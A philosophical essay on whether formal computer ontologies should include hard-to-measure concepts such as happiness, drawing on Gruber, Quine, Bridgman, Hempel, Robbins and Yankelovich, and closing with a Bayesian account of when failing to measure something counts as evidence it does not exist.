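# Whether Formal Ontologies Should Leave Out Happiness and Other Things That Are Hard to Measure

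## What a formal ontology is and what the dispute is about

A formal ontology is a machine-readable list of the kinds of things that a computer system can represent, with rules for those kinds. Engineers write ontologies so that programs built by different people use the same word for the same thing. If a hospital and an insurer both keep records about "patients", a shared ontology defines what counts as a patient in both databases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems* traces the practice in computing to the expert systems of the 1970s, which were programs that held specialist knowledge in symbolic form. It lists search, engineering and biology among the uses of ontologies.

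The word "ontology" comes from philosophy, where it means the study of what exists. Borrowing it causes some confusion, because a philosopher who denies that happiness exists is making a claim about the world, while an engineer who leaves happiness out of a data model may only be saving work. The dispute is about whether engineers should leave out happiness and other things that are hard to measure, and whether leaving them out is evidence about what exists.

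### A five-line example

Suppose someone wants to model people, their jobs and how they feel. A very small model could look like this:

```
1. Categories:  Person, Job, Happiness
2. Relations:   holds(Person, Job), feels(Person, Happiness)
3. Axiom:       ∀x ( Happiness(x) → ∃y ( Person(y) ∧ feels(y, x) ) )
4. Instance:    Person(Ana)
5. Instance:    Job(post17), with holds(Ana, post17)
```

A category is a kind of thing, and an instance is an individual case of it. Ana is an instance of Person, and post17, the position she holds, is an instance of Job. Ana's happiness on Tuesday would be an instance of Happiness. A relation links instances to each other. An axiom is a rule that every instance must obey. The axiom in line 3 means that for any x, if x is a case of happiness, then some person y feels x. With a further axiom that no job is a person, a reasoning program could catch the mistake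 if a clerk recorded that post17 feels happy.

Lines 1 to 3 are the ontology itself. Lines 4 and 5 belong to what engineers call a knowledge base, a store of statements about particular things that uses the ontology's vocabulary. The distinction isn't strict, and some ontologies also list individuals. The five lines include no statement that Ana, or anyone else, is happy.

### Gruber's definition, and what he meant by "exists"

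The standard definition comes from Thomas Gruber's *Toward Principles for the Design of Ontologies Used for Knowledge Sharing* (1993), although people usually cite a companion paper, his *A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications* (1993). Gruber defined an ontology as "an explicit specification of a conceptualization", and a conceptualization as a simplified view of the world that someone wishes to represent for some purpose. In *Toward Principles*, he added a remark that sounds much more drastic: "For AI systems, what 'exists' is that which can be represented."

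Gruber's remark states a convention about systems, so it doesn't imply that happiness does not exist if a system cannot represent it. The next sentence shows why he put "exists" in quotation marks. It introduces the universe of discourse, the set of objects that a given formalism can represent. The x in line 3 of the example ranges only over that set. So "exists" is shorthand for "is among the things that this program's statements can be about". Read as a claim about the world, the remark would have the absurd result that Ana stops being happy when an engineer deletes a word from a file. Gruber also treats ontologies as designed artifacts, which people should judge by their purpose "rather than based on a priori notions of naturalness or Truth".

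Gruber's own engineering example supports the same conclusion. To let programs exchange equations about machines, he needed a category for physical quantities, such as the length of a piece of railway track. His first draft defined a quantity as a number of a certain computer precision paired with one of seven units (metre, second, kilogram and so on). He rejected that draft, arguing that the precision belongs to the computer's encoding and that what people mean by a length does not depend on any particular list of units. He took a physical quantity to be the extent of some property in the world, however anyone represents or measures it.

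This does not apply directly to happiness, because Gruber's quantities still need a magnitude and a unit, and happiness has no agreed unit. But a modeller doesn't have to enter happiness as a quantity. In the example it is a category like Job, and jobs have no unit either.

### What a definition commits its author to

It would still matter if merely writing "Happiness" into a model smuggled in the claim that there is some. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through the parallel case of unicorns. Compare two formulas:

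```
∃x unicorn(x)
∀x ( unicorn(x) → ∃y ( horn(y) ∧ part(y, x) ) )
```

The top line means that a unicorn exists, which is a strong and presumably mistaken commitment. The bottom line means only that anything that is a unicorn has a horn. This is a weak commitment that holds even in a world without unicorns, since nothing there could break the rule.

Philosophers usually explain the difference with a test due to W. V. Quine, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Commitment* calls the orthodox view. On this test, a theory commits its holder to whatever must be among the values of its variables for the theory to be true. The top formula is true only if a unicorn is among those values, while the bottom one can be true without one. The same entry separates ontological commitment, which concerns the things that must exist if a theory is true, from ideological commitment,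 which concerns the concepts the theory can express. Line 3 of the example has the same form as the weak unicorn formula, so defining Happiness adds a concept without claiming that anyone is happy.

Two qualifications seem worth making. The first is that weak commitments can combine into a strong one. Suppose a modeller adds the innocent-looking axiom that every person feels some happiness, however little:

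```
∀x ( Person(x) → ∃y ( Happiness(y) ∧ feels(x, y) ) )
```

Together with line 4, which makes Ana a person, this axiom entails that at least one case of happiness exists, even though nobody has asked Ana whether she is happy. Anyone who worries that a model implicitly assumes happiness exists has reason to examine axioms like this one, but not to object to the word "happiness" itself.

The other qualification is that a definition of Happiness can add almost no commitment by Quine's test and still burden the ontology's users. Gruber uses "commitment" in a more practical way, to mean that a program or person acts consistently with an ontology's definitions. Each added term therefore gives everyone who shares the vocabulary one more term to use properly.

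### Which happiness?

"Happiness" has several meanings, though the example has so far treated it as one thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* distinguishes two senses in the philosophical literature. Some writers mean a state of mind, and others mean a life that goes well for the person living it, which philosophers now more often call well-being. Those who mean a state of mind disagree about which state. Some identify happiness with feeling, either the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience or a person's overall emotional condition. Others identify it with life satisfaction, a favourable attitude to one's life as a whole.

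Even in ordinary cases, a person can have one of these without another. An artist may suffer a great deal and still be satisfied with her life because she wholeheartedly endorses it. A cancer patient may be more satisfied than he was before the diagnosis, because he now looks at his life differently, and yet believe he is worse off. Calling a life happy in the well-being sense is a value judgement, so two people could agree on every fact about Genghis Khan's state of mind and still disagree about whether his life was happy. One might think that getting what you want is what benefits a person, and the other that a life of evildoing is a sad one.

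Careless use of the word "happiness" causes purely verbal disputes. For example, a psychologist reports on life satisfaction and a critic objects that achievement matters too, but they are discussing different things. In a formal model, a single category covering all three senses would let a program wrongly infer Ana's mood on Tuesday from a questionnaire about her life as a whole.

The obvious remedy is to use three categories, such as Feeling, LifeSatisfaction and WellBeing. This would also partly meet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's requirement that ontology builders reject any concept that no one can precisely distinguish from its neighbours. The three are also hard to measure for different reasons. Feelings are private and fleeting. Some research suggests that people make up their reports of life satisfaction on the spot, influenced by the weather or by having just found a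 coin. Measuring well-being requires some view of what is good for a person, which no instrument provides.

### Abstract is not the same as hard to measure

Philosophers have no settled account of what makes something abstract, so it is not enough to say that happiness is too abstract for a formal model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abstract Objects* (2001) notes that "happiness" is an abstract noun in everyday language, like "democracy" and "motherhood". But on the account that the entry treats as standard, an abstract object has no location in space and causes nothing. Philosophers often add that it has no location in time. Numbers are the model case, and mathematical functions such as cosine also have no location.

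Suppose Ana was happy last Tuesday. Her happiness is hard to measure, but it is not plainly abstract. Taken as a feeling, it began and ended, and it presumably had causes (a letter, a good lunch) and effects (she sang on the stairs), so it looks concrete by the tests of time and causation. Its place in space is less clear, since mental events may have a time without having a location. Some philosophers also hold that certain conscious states have no effects at all, though they do not normally call those states abstract. Not everything has to be either concrete or abstract. If Ana's happiness is what philosophers call a trope, a particular instance of a property, like the redness of one apple, then it belongs clearly to neither class.

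Whether something is abstract also doesn't determine how hard it is to measure. The number 10 is abstract, but its size is easy to find out, while a particular whale in mid-ocean is concrete and very hard to weigh.

"Abstract" also has an older sense, which describes a general idea formed by ignoring the differences between cases, such as the idea of whiteness formed from white things. The category Happiness may well be abstract in this sense, but so are Person and Job, and no one proposes to delete them for that reason.

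Ontology builders sometimes merge these ideas. *The Arabic Ontology* (Jarrar, 2022), a formal catalogue of the concepts that Arabic words express, defines an abstract entity as one that exists only in the mind, has no place or time, and cannot be measured. But it classifies happiness as a state, like illness and sitting, rather than as an abstract entity. A state depends on whoever is in it.

### Three questions that run together

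The dispute contains three separate questions: whether happiness exists, whether anyone can measure it, and whether a particular model should include it.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a program that helps chemists synthesise drugs, which might have no category for drug interactions. That omission would reflect the program's purpose, and nobody would conclude from it that drugs don't interact or that pharmacologists can't study how they do. Conversely, unicorns don't exist and no one will ever measure one, yet an ontology of folklore would be poor without them.

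The philosopher Simon Knutsson separates three questions about happiness and suffering: whether certain amounts of them exist, whether people could know those amounts, and whether someone could measure them. The first is a question about what the world is like. The amounts could exist even if people had no way to know them.

Researchers do treat existence and measurement as separate questions. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that feelings are cardinal in nature, meaning that the size of the gap between two levels of feeling is a real fact. *A Happy Probability* (2024), a working paper from Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre, points out that he offered no argument that the measures are cardinal too, so his position leaves the question of measurement open. *The comparability of subjective scales*, from the Happier Lives Institute, goes further, concluding that people's ratings of their own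 feelings are cardinally comparable, or close enough to treat as such. Neither position settles whether the ontology for a particular system, such as payroll, needs a category for feelings.

People usually go wrong by concluding that what is hard to measure does not exist. The American government's use of body counts to track success in the Vietnam War prompted the sociologist Daniel Yankelovich to describe this mistake in four steps. People first measure what is easy to measure. They then disregard the rest or give it an arbitrary number, presume that it is unimportant, and finally say that it "really doesn't exist". *Nothing matters* (2019) quotes Yankelovich as calling the last step suicide. He thought the first step was fine as far as it goes, and that seems right. An engineer can reasonably choose to model only what is easy to measure, but it is a mistake to then treat the model as a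 complete list of what exists.

### Missing terms, missing facts and denials

A model can leave out Ana's happiness in two ways, both different from explicitly denying that she is happy. It can lack the term, as it would if someone deleted the category Happiness from the five lines, along with the relation and the axiom that use it. No one could then record that Ana is happy or that she isn't, or query the system about it. Or it can have the term but lack the fact, as in the example. "Is Ana happy?" is then a proper query, but nothing in the knowledge base bears on the answer. The program returns "no" if its designers chose a closed-world rule, which treats whatever is not stated or derivable as false, and "unknown" if they chose an open-world rule, which treats it as unknown.

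A denial is a further statement that someone has to write down:

```
¬∃x Happiness(x)
```

This means that there is no happiness anywhere. Writing it requires the term "Happiness", so a modeller who has left that term out can neither deny nor assert in the ontology that happiness exists. It would therefore be odd to read the omission as a covert denial.

According to Gruber, programs that share an ontology must use its terms consistently, but their knowledge need not be complete. Each may contain information that the others lack, and none has to answer every question that the vocabulary can express.

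### The two cases in brief

Those who would exclude happiness can appeal to Gruber's rule of minimal commitment, which is to define only the terms that the shared task needs. They can also argue that a term nobody measures or defines precisely will mean something different to each user, even though its entries look as exact as a job title. On this view, it is better to store what people can check, such as hours worked or answers to a questionnaire, and leave the interpretation to the reader of the data.

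Those who would include happiness answer that leaving it out is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an error of omission wherever happiness matters to the task, since no one can then record it, ask about it or write a rule that protects it. They can add that the difficulty of measuring happiness is a reason to mark the entries as uncertain, and that a term can be worth including even when the science is unsettled. Jarrar, for example, classifies the kinds of love and hate from good dictionaries because neither scientists nor other experts could settle them.

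## Philosophical arguments for excluding the unmeasurable, and the replies

An engineer can leave happiness out of a payroll system to save work without needing a philosophical argument. Some physicists, psychologists and economists have defended the much stronger claim that words for unmeasurable things have no place in any serious description of the world. If one of their arguments worked, the questions of whether something exists, whether it can be measured and whether an ontology should include it would be far less separate than they look. None of the arguments seems to establish this claim, but they fail at different points, and some support narrower restrictions that a modeller might well accept.

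### Operationalism

Percy Bridgman, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1946, had a practical reason to distrust quantities that nobody could measure. He produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had before, which broke every existing gauge, so he had to invent new ways of measuring pressure before he could say what he had achieved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts that Einstein's special theory of relativity also unsettled him. Physicists had long talked about distant events happening at the same time without specifying how anyone would check. Einstein specified a procedure, using light signals that meet at the midpoint, and Bridgman thought physicists could have avoided a revolution in their field if they had asked for one earlier.

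In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), Bridgman wrote that a concept "is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". Philosophers call this view operationalism. Applied to happiness, it gives the following argument:

1. A concept means nothing more than the operations by which people measure it.
2. Nobody has operations that measure happiness.
3. So the word "happiness" means nothing, and an ontology should not contain it.

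Even if this argument were sound, it would not show that happiness doesn't exist. If the word "happiness" has no meaning, neither does "there is no happiness", so an operationalist who deletes the category can neither affirm nor deny that anyone is happy.

The claim that nobody has operations for happiness is also weaker than it looks, because operationalism makes measurement very easy. If a firm asks its staff to rate their happiness from 0 to 10, that is an operation, so it fixes a concept. The philosopher Donald Gillies emphasised that on the most extreme version of operationalism, it is pointless to ask whether a measuring method is valid, because the method defines what it measures. On that view, the firm's questionnaire would measure "happiness" perfectly, and so would a rival firm's count of smiles, although the two firms would be using one word for two concepts. An operationalist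 therefore has no objection to a category called HappinessRating, but she has to reject the idea that a rating could be wrong about how an employee feels. Most people who doubt that happiness can be measured are worried about exactly that kind of error, so they can't consistently appeal to operationalism.

Bridgman's principle that a concept means nothing more than the operations used to measure it has a poor record even in physics. In the eighteenth century, the English potter Josiah Wedgwood could not measure the heat of his kilns with a mercury thermometer, because the mercury vaporised and the glass melted. He noticed that clay shrinks in great heat, so he built a temperature scale by assuming that the shrinkage was proportional to the temperature, with zero at red heat. This zero was above the boiling point of mercury, so his scale did not overlap with the mercury thermometer's. Under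 Bridgman's principle, Wedgwood had therefore invented a new concept, unrelated to the temperature that a mercury thermometer measures.

Neither Wedgwood nor his readers took it that way. They wanted to know what his numbers were in Fahrenheit, so he used the expansion of silver to link the two scales and calculated that his air-furnace reached 21,877°F. The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected to results of this kind. Anyone who worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts very soon after it reaches a bright red heat, but Wedgwood's figures put its melting point four and a half times higher than red heat. The small amount of extra fuel and draught needed to melt it could not account for such a gap.

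Daniell's objection depended on rough beliefs that people already held, such as that fire heats whatever it acts on and that burning more fuel produces more heat, rather than on a better thermometer. If "temperature" above red heat had meant only the shrinkage of Wedgwood's clay, Daniell would have had nothing to disagree with.

Hasok Chang, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, still thinks operations matter. He argues that many operations give a word meaning without measuring anything (a foundry worker can know how to melt iron without knowing its temperature), and he recommends Bridgman's caution about extending a concept to cases where no operations support it. Happiness does fairly well by this standard. People believed that grief lowers it and good company raises it long before anyone designed a questionnaire, and they can use such beliefs to reject a silly measure, much as Daniell did.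 Happiness compares less well with temperature in another respect. Physicists can check different kinds of thermometer against each other where their ranges overlap, and whether measures of happiness agree to anything like that degree is an empirical question.

A separate difficulty appears as soon as someone writes an operational definition in a formal language, so it should interest ontology builders in particular. Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, explains it with a definition from the psychologist Edward Tolman and two colleagues, who said that a rat "expects food" at a place if, under certain test conditions, it will run down the path that points there. Here is the same kind of definition for happiness:

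```
Happy(x) ↔ ( Asked(x) → AnswersSevenOrMore(x) )
```

In standard logic, an if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part false. For a person whom nobody has asked, the part in brackets is therefore true, and the definition makes that person happy. A company that never surveyed its staff would have a perfectly happy workforce. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who discovered the problem, proposed moving the test condition to the front:

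```
Asked(x) → ( Happy(x) ↔ AnswersSevenOrMore(x) )
```

Carnap's repair settles who is happy among the people who were asked and leaves it open for everyone else. But if "happy" could still be true or false of people who weren't asked, it means more than the test, so anyone who accepts the repair has given up strict operationalism.

Hempel also argues that if a written test simply defines intelligence, psychologists can't extend the concept to toddlers or animals without replacing the definition. He concedes that replacing a definition is not a logical fault, but says that scientists normally treat a test as detecting symptoms of something and expect to find more symptoms later.

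In 1938 Bridgman himself admitted that his talk of synonymy was "obviously going too far when taken out of context", and he accepted concepts that connect with measurement only indirectly, such as the stress inside a solid body. Even the behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner says that the original wording "cannot be taken literally", in the extract on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28* page. Behaviourists adopted operationalism to get private experience out of psychology, but Bridgman insisted that the checking and judging in science were as private as his own toothache. His views therefore give little support to keeping feelings out of a model.

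### The theoretician's dilemma

One could grant that "happiness" has a meaning and still deny that anybody needs the word. Skinner argued this way about psychology. If something observable causes a hidden inner state, and the inner state causes observable behaviour, then the behaviour must depend in some lawful way on the observable cause, and psychologists can skip the middle link. Hempel turned this into a general argument about theoretical terms, which are words for things that nobody can directly observe:

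1. If theoretical terms do their job, which is to connect observations with one another, then they are unnecessary, because a law could connect the observations directly.
2. If theoretical terms don't do their job, then they are surely unnecessary.
3. They either do their job or they don't.
4. So theoretical terms are unnecessary.

The surprising claim is that terms which work well are unnecessary, and there is more to be said for it than one might expect. Hempel's easy case is specific gravity. A solid floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's, and since specific gravity is just weight divided by volume, anyone could write "weight divided by volume" and never use the term again. Happiness has no such definition. But logicians have found methods that remove even undefined terms, and a toy theory, which any real workforce would refute within a week, is enough to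 show how they work:

```
LongHours(x) → ¬Happy(x)
¬Happy(x) → Resigns(x)
```

An ontology might include the rules that anyone who works long hours is not happy, and that anyone who is not happy resigns. We assume that hours and resignations are observable and happiness isn't.

The logician William Craig published his method in 1953. It first lists every statement that follows from the theory and contains only observational words, such as `LongHours(x) → Resigns(x)` in the toy theory. It then removes many, but not all, of the statements that merely reword others, and makes the rest the axioms of a new theory. The new theory has exactly the same consequences about hours and resignations as the old one, but it doesn't contain the word "happy". Craig proved that this works for almost any theory with definite rules. However, the new theory always has infinitely many axioms, even when a single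 sentence would have been enough, and Craig admitted that they fail to "provide genuine insight".

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, had described a shorter route in 1929. It replaces the unwanted word with a variable and adds, at the front, that some property fills the gap:

```
∃H ∀x ( (LongHours(x) → ¬H(x)) ∧ (¬H(x) → Resigns(x)) )
```

This means that there is some property H such that people who work long hours lack H, and whoever lacks H resigns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) confirms that such a sentence has the same observational consequences as the theory it replaces. Hempel objected that the sentence still asserts the existence of something of the kind the theory described, without naming it.

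However, removing the name also removes the connection between H and feelings. In the toy theory, H could be the property of not resigning, and Ramsey's sentence would then be true for reasons unrelated to how anyone feels.

Reasoning about individual people also suffers. Suppose Ana worked short hours and resigned anyway. Then "some property H fits the theory and Ana has it" and "some property H fits the theory and Ana lacks it" are both true, because H can stand for a different property in each. In the original theory, "Ana was happy" and "Ana was not happy" contradict each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as the remaining difficulty for Ramsey's approach, because nobody has a way of translating single theoretical sentences that respects both his account of their meaning and ordinary logic. Carnap's remedy was to add that if some property fits, then the original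 theory is true as originally worded, which restores the reasoning by bringing back the word "happy". The loss matters a great deal for an ontology, since people usually create a category to record and query individual cases.

Hempel's own answer to the dilemma is that a theory has other purposes besides connecting observations by strict deduction. In his example, a theory includes the rules that white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, vegetable oils and ether, burns the skin, and has an ignition temperature of 30°C. Another rule is that anything with that ignition temperature bursts into flame when the air around it gets hotter than 30°C. None of the observable signs is enough to prove that a substance is white phosphorus.

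No observation strictly follows from any other under these rules alone, so Craig's method produces a theory consisting only of logical truths, with no empirical content. Ramsey's sentence also has no empirical content here, because a property that nothing has would make it true. Yet a chemist who finds all five signs in one lump can reasonably infer that it is probably white phosphorus, and so predict that it will catch fire in warm air. The chemist needs the theoretical term to make this prediction. Hempel adds that theories with such terms are more economical and suggest more new research. He concludes that the dilemma wrongly assumes that a theory's only purpose is strict deduction between observations.

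Happiness presumably works in a similar way. A cheerful manner, sound sleep and kind words about colleagues are each weak evidence that Ana is happy, but together they make it more likely that she is, and so more likely that she will do other things happy people tend to do.

This answer shows only that some theoretical terms are worth keeping. Hempel imagines a theory that consists of the axioms of some branch of geometry and a single rule that if the axioms hold, so do all the facts psychologists have observed about how animals learn. The theory implies those facts, but it is worthless. The term Happiness is equally worthless if a modeller connects it to the data only by one convenient rule.

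Skinner's advice also remains reasonable for a model with one fixed purpose. If a firm only wants to forecast resignations and already knows how they depend on hours, it can leave happiness out and the forecasts will be no worse. But unlike phosphorus, happiness matters to people for more than what it predicts. A hospital that wants to know whether its patients feel better can't find out from a perfect forecast of their discharge dates. Under the dilemma, a term is useful only when it connects observations, which leaves out the main reason anyone would want a category for happiness. This objection seems more serious than Hempel's, at least in this case.

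"Happy" may not be a theoretical term. Hempel allows that "observation" could include introspection, and he suggests that words like "hungry" and "tired" might count as basic vocabulary because observers largely agree on when to use them. "Happy" may be a less clear case, but people don't normally need a theory to notice that they are in a good mood. Some philosophers, including David Lewis, call a term theoretical only in relation to the theory that introduced it, and no scientific theory introduced "happy". Hempel also later lost confidence in the picture of theories his paper relied on, calling it "misleading in several respects", though "not strictly untenable" (quoted in Lutz, *On Hempel on Hempel*).

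Hempel holds that saying the things a theory describes exist amounts to saying that the theory is true or, more strictly, that its Ramsey sentence is true. He adds that whether they exist doesn't depend on whether we could do without the terms for them. For example, the term "specific gravity" is entirely dispensable, but corks still have a lower specific gravity than water.

### Comparing one person's happiness with another's

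The best-known economist's objection is more limited. Earlier economists had argued that an extra pound brings more satisfaction to a poor person than to a rich one, so that moving money from rich to poor increases the total. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins, of the London School of Economics, replied that this was not a scientific result:

1. A science may state only what observation could in principle check.
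2. No observation could check whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's.
3. So economics, as a science, cannot state that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's.

Robbins accepted that people compare the satisfaction of different people all the time and that politics could hardly do without such comparisons. He objected to economists presenting an ethical assumption, that people have similar capacities for satisfaction, as a finding.

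It is easiest to see how little this argument excludes by writing the comparison down:

```
feels(Ana, h1)
feels(Ben, h2)
greaterThan(h1, h2)
```

Robbins's argument applies to `greaterThan(h1, h2)` only when h1 and h2 are feelings of different people. A modeller who accepts it can keep the category Happiness, record that Ana and Ben both have some, and add a rule that `greaterThan` may hold only between feelings of the same person. The modeller can still record that Ana was happier on Tuesday than on Monday.

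Whether she should add that rule depends on what counts as checking. Nobody can look into two minds and compare them, but physicists can't see magnetic fields either, and they infer them from their effects. A man screaming with a kidney stone and a man with a slight itch give observers a good deal of evidence about who is worse off. Robbins could answer that this inference assumes the two men's minds are alike, which is what is in doubt. That answer has some force. It seems to leave real uncertainty about fine comparisons between people in similar circumstances, but it is much harder to believe that it leaves any doubt about which of these two men is worse off.

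### Preferences in place of feelings

During the first half of the twentieth century, economists largely stopped describing welfare as a state of mind and turned to choices, which anyone can observe. Many philosophers of well-being moved in the same direction. The economist Wilfred Beckerman, defending national income as a measure of welfare in 1975, dismissed happiness on the ground that science has no objective measure of it. People who argue like this rarely spell out their reasoning, but the most plausible version goes roughly as follows:

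1. An acceptable account of well-being must make well-being measurable.
2. To measure something, one needs an observable ranking that is consistent, so that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C.
3. People's choices supply such a ranking, and their feelings do not.
4. So well-being consists in getting what one prefers, and not in being happy.

Choices don't supply the ranking this argument needs, so it doesn't give a modeller a reason to replace Happiness with a category for preferences. Research by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, among others, found that people choose differently when the same options are described in different words, and that they sometimes choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. A defender of preferences could say that what matters is what Ana would choose if she were fully informed and perfectly rational. But nobody can observe those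 hypothetical choices, so a test strict enough to exclude happiness also excludes preferences.

The test is also too strict. Doctors measure blood pressure without first establishing a consistent observable ranking of patients. Psychologists commonly start instead by supposing that a hidden quantity exists, then write a questionnaire for it and check whether the answers rise and fall with other things as expected. An attempt to measure happiness this way could fail, but nobody can know that before looking at the results.

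The demand that well-being be measurable is perhaps the strangest part of the argument. Utilitarians need to add up well-being across people, which gives them a reason to hope that it comes in amounts but isn't evidence that it does.

None of this shows that happiness is what makes a life go well. A person who has lived in poverty for decades may have learned to be content with very little, but few people would conclude that poverty has done her no harm. Replacing a supposedly unmeasurable thing with a questionnaire also creates the risk that people will treat the score as the thing itself. If a category holds survey answers, naming it SurveyAnswer would reduce that risk.

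### Quine's criterion

Quine (1948) argues in *On What There Is* that a theory is committed to the existence of whatever its variables must range over. Whether those things can be measured is irrelevant to this test, so someone who holds a theory about unmeasurable things is as committed to their existence as someone whose theory is about measurable ones.

For a formal model, the commitment depends on how the modeller writes things down. These two lines give much the same news about Ana:

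```
happy(Ana)
∃x ( Happiness(x) ∧ feels(Ana, x) )
```

The formula `happy(Ana)` requires only one object to exist, Ana. The longer formula also requires a second object, the happiness that Ana feels. Quine thought that we can call houses, roses and sunsets red without admitting a further thing, redness, that they share. A modeller who wants to assume fewer kinds of things could treat happiness the same way, deleting the category and keeping the word as a description of people. She could still record who is happy, though it would be more awkward to record when an episode of happiness began or what caused it. One can therefore object to treating happiness as an object without objecting to modelling it.

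Hempel applies the criterion to Ramsey's method. A sentence that begins "there is some property H" quantifies over properties, so anyone who accepts it is committed to properties. Philosophers who reject properties therefore won't accept the method as a way of avoiding commitments.

Quine's criterion identifies what must exist for a theory to be true, but not whether the theory is true. Under the criterion, for example, an astrologer is committed to planetary influences, even though there are none. Choosing between theories requires evidence, and measurement is one kind of evidence. How much a failed measurement should lower confidence that a thing exists is a question about probability, which Quine's criterion does not address.

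The criterion also does not imply that things left out of a model do not exist. A payroll system whose variables range only over people, jobs and sums of money can represent pay accurately whether or not anyone on the payroll is happy.

### From a policy to a claim about the world

Many people who conclude that unmeasurable things don't exist use none of these arguments. They drift into the conclusion through the four steps Yankelovich described, which begin with measuring what is easy to measure and end with denying that the rest exists. This mistake is usually called the McNamara fallacy, after Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during much of the Vietnam War.

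Yankelovich published the steps in 1971 and again in 1972, with different wording. In the 1971 version, as writers usually quote it, the second step is to disregard whatever one can't easily measure or put a number on. The 1972 version adds the option of giving it an arbitrary number instead. A modeller who follows the later wording can therefore take the second step without leaving anything out, by keeping the category Happiness and filling it with made-up scores.

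The first two steps, measuring what is easy and disregarding the rest, are actions that may be sensible or foolish, but not true or false. The third step is to presume that what is hard to measure isn't important, which can be false. This change is easy to miss because "happiness isn't important for calculating wages" is a harmless judgement about a task, but dropping the last three words turns it into a claim about people's lives. The fourth step is to claim that what is hard to measure doesn't exist.

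A payroll manager who deletes the Happiness field has reached the second step. He reaches the third if he later tells the board that morale can't matter much because it appears in no report. He reaches the fourth if he tells them that the firm has no such thing as morale, since his only evidence is the absence of a field he deleted himself.

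## When failure to measure something is evidence against it

The payroll manager's reports would have left out morale whether or not the firm had any, so the omission was no evidence either way. If he had instead sent patient interviewers to talk to every employee in confidence, and they had found no one who enjoyed any part of the job, that would have been strong evidence against good morale. Failing to find something is therefore only sometimes evidence against its existence, and probability theory gives a fairly exact account of when it is.

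### Bayes' rule and the two probabilities

The account needs two probabilities. The first, the escape probability, is the probability that a measurement fails if the thing exists. The second is the probability that the measurement fails if the thing does not exist. This can be lower than 100% because instruments and observers give false alarms.

Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change a probability, combines them like this:

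```
 P(exists | fails)          P(exists)         P(fails | exists)
-----------------------  =  -------------  ×  -----------------------
 P(not exists | fails)      P(not exists)     P(fails | not exists)
```

The upright bar means "given that". The left side shows the odds that the thing exists after the measurement has failed. These equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the last fraction, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. If that ratio is 1, the failure leaves the odds unchanged, and the further it falls below 1, the more the failure counts against the thing's existence.

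Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that a thing exists, which is odds of 1 to 1, and knows that the measurement is certain to fail if it doesn't. If a real thing would escape the instrument 95% of the time, a failure changes the odds to 0.95 to 1, and the probability drops only to about 49%. If a real thing would escape 5% of the time, the odds become 0.05 to 1, and the probability drops to about 5%. The starting point matters as well:

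| Chance that a real thing escapes | After failure, starting from 50% | After failure, starting from 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 49% | 99% |
| 50% | 33% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 83% |

Repeated failures to measure something add up as evidence against it if they are independent. If twenty independent tests would each miss a real thing 95% of the time, and all twenty find nothing, the probability that the thing exists falls from 50% to about 26%. But if all twenty share a defect, such as the same badly worded question on a questionnaire, the later failures add almost nothing to the first.

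If something is hard to measure, an attempt to measure it would probably fail even if it existed, so the harder it is to measure, the less anyone can conclude from a failure. Yankelovich's fourth step, from "hard to measure" to "doesn't exist", is therefore weakest for the things people apply it to. Still, if every attempt to measure an unfamiliar thing has failed, that is a slight reason to doubt that it exists, because many real things are easy to measure and nobody can measure a thing that doesn't exist. For happiness this reason seems weak, because private and short-lived feelings would be hard to measure even if they existed.

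### Why the slogan is false

People often answer arguments from failed measurement with the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". It goes back at least to an 1895 dispute about some out-of-place boulders in England. Most geologists thought glaciers had carried them there. Henry Howorth suggested that Danish pirates had brought some of them as anchors, and asked where the glacier's moraine was, the bank of debris that a glacier leaves at its front. The geologist Thomas Sheppard replied that a missing moraine would not rule out an ice sheet, and credited the slogan to a colleague, Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell himself argued from absence. He rejected the theory that the sea had once covered the land, because the sea would have left traces all over the country and geologists had found hardly any.

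Bell could reasonably hold both views, since a moraine might easily go missing while the traces of a whole sea would not. But the slogan is false as a general rule. The probability that a thing exists before a search is the average of its probability after a find and its probability after a failure, weighted by how likely each result is. In the case above with a 95% escape probability, the chance of a find is 2.5%, and a find would raise the probability of existence to 100%. The chance of failure is 97.5%, and failure would leave it at 48.7%. The weighted average is 50%, the same as before the search. If a find would raise the probability, a failure has to lower it, or the average would be too high.

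The philosopher Elliott Sober, who made a Bayesian argument of this kind in 2009, also explained why people still repeat the slogan. In many cases nobody had much chance of finding the thing, so failing to find it is only very weak evidence against it, and treating that as no evidence usually does no harm. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) reach a similar conclusion about the fallacy of inferring that something is false because nobody has shown it to be true. They argue that the textbook examples are weak arguments rather than unsound ones.

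The slogan is strictly true when a measurement is equally likely to fail whether or not the thing exists. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) uses Bertrand Russell's example of a china teapot that orbits the Sun and is too small for anyone on Earth to detect. Astronomers will fail to see the teapot whether or not it is there, so their failure is no evidence against it. We can still be confident that there is no such teapot, but that is because nobody is likely to have put one there.

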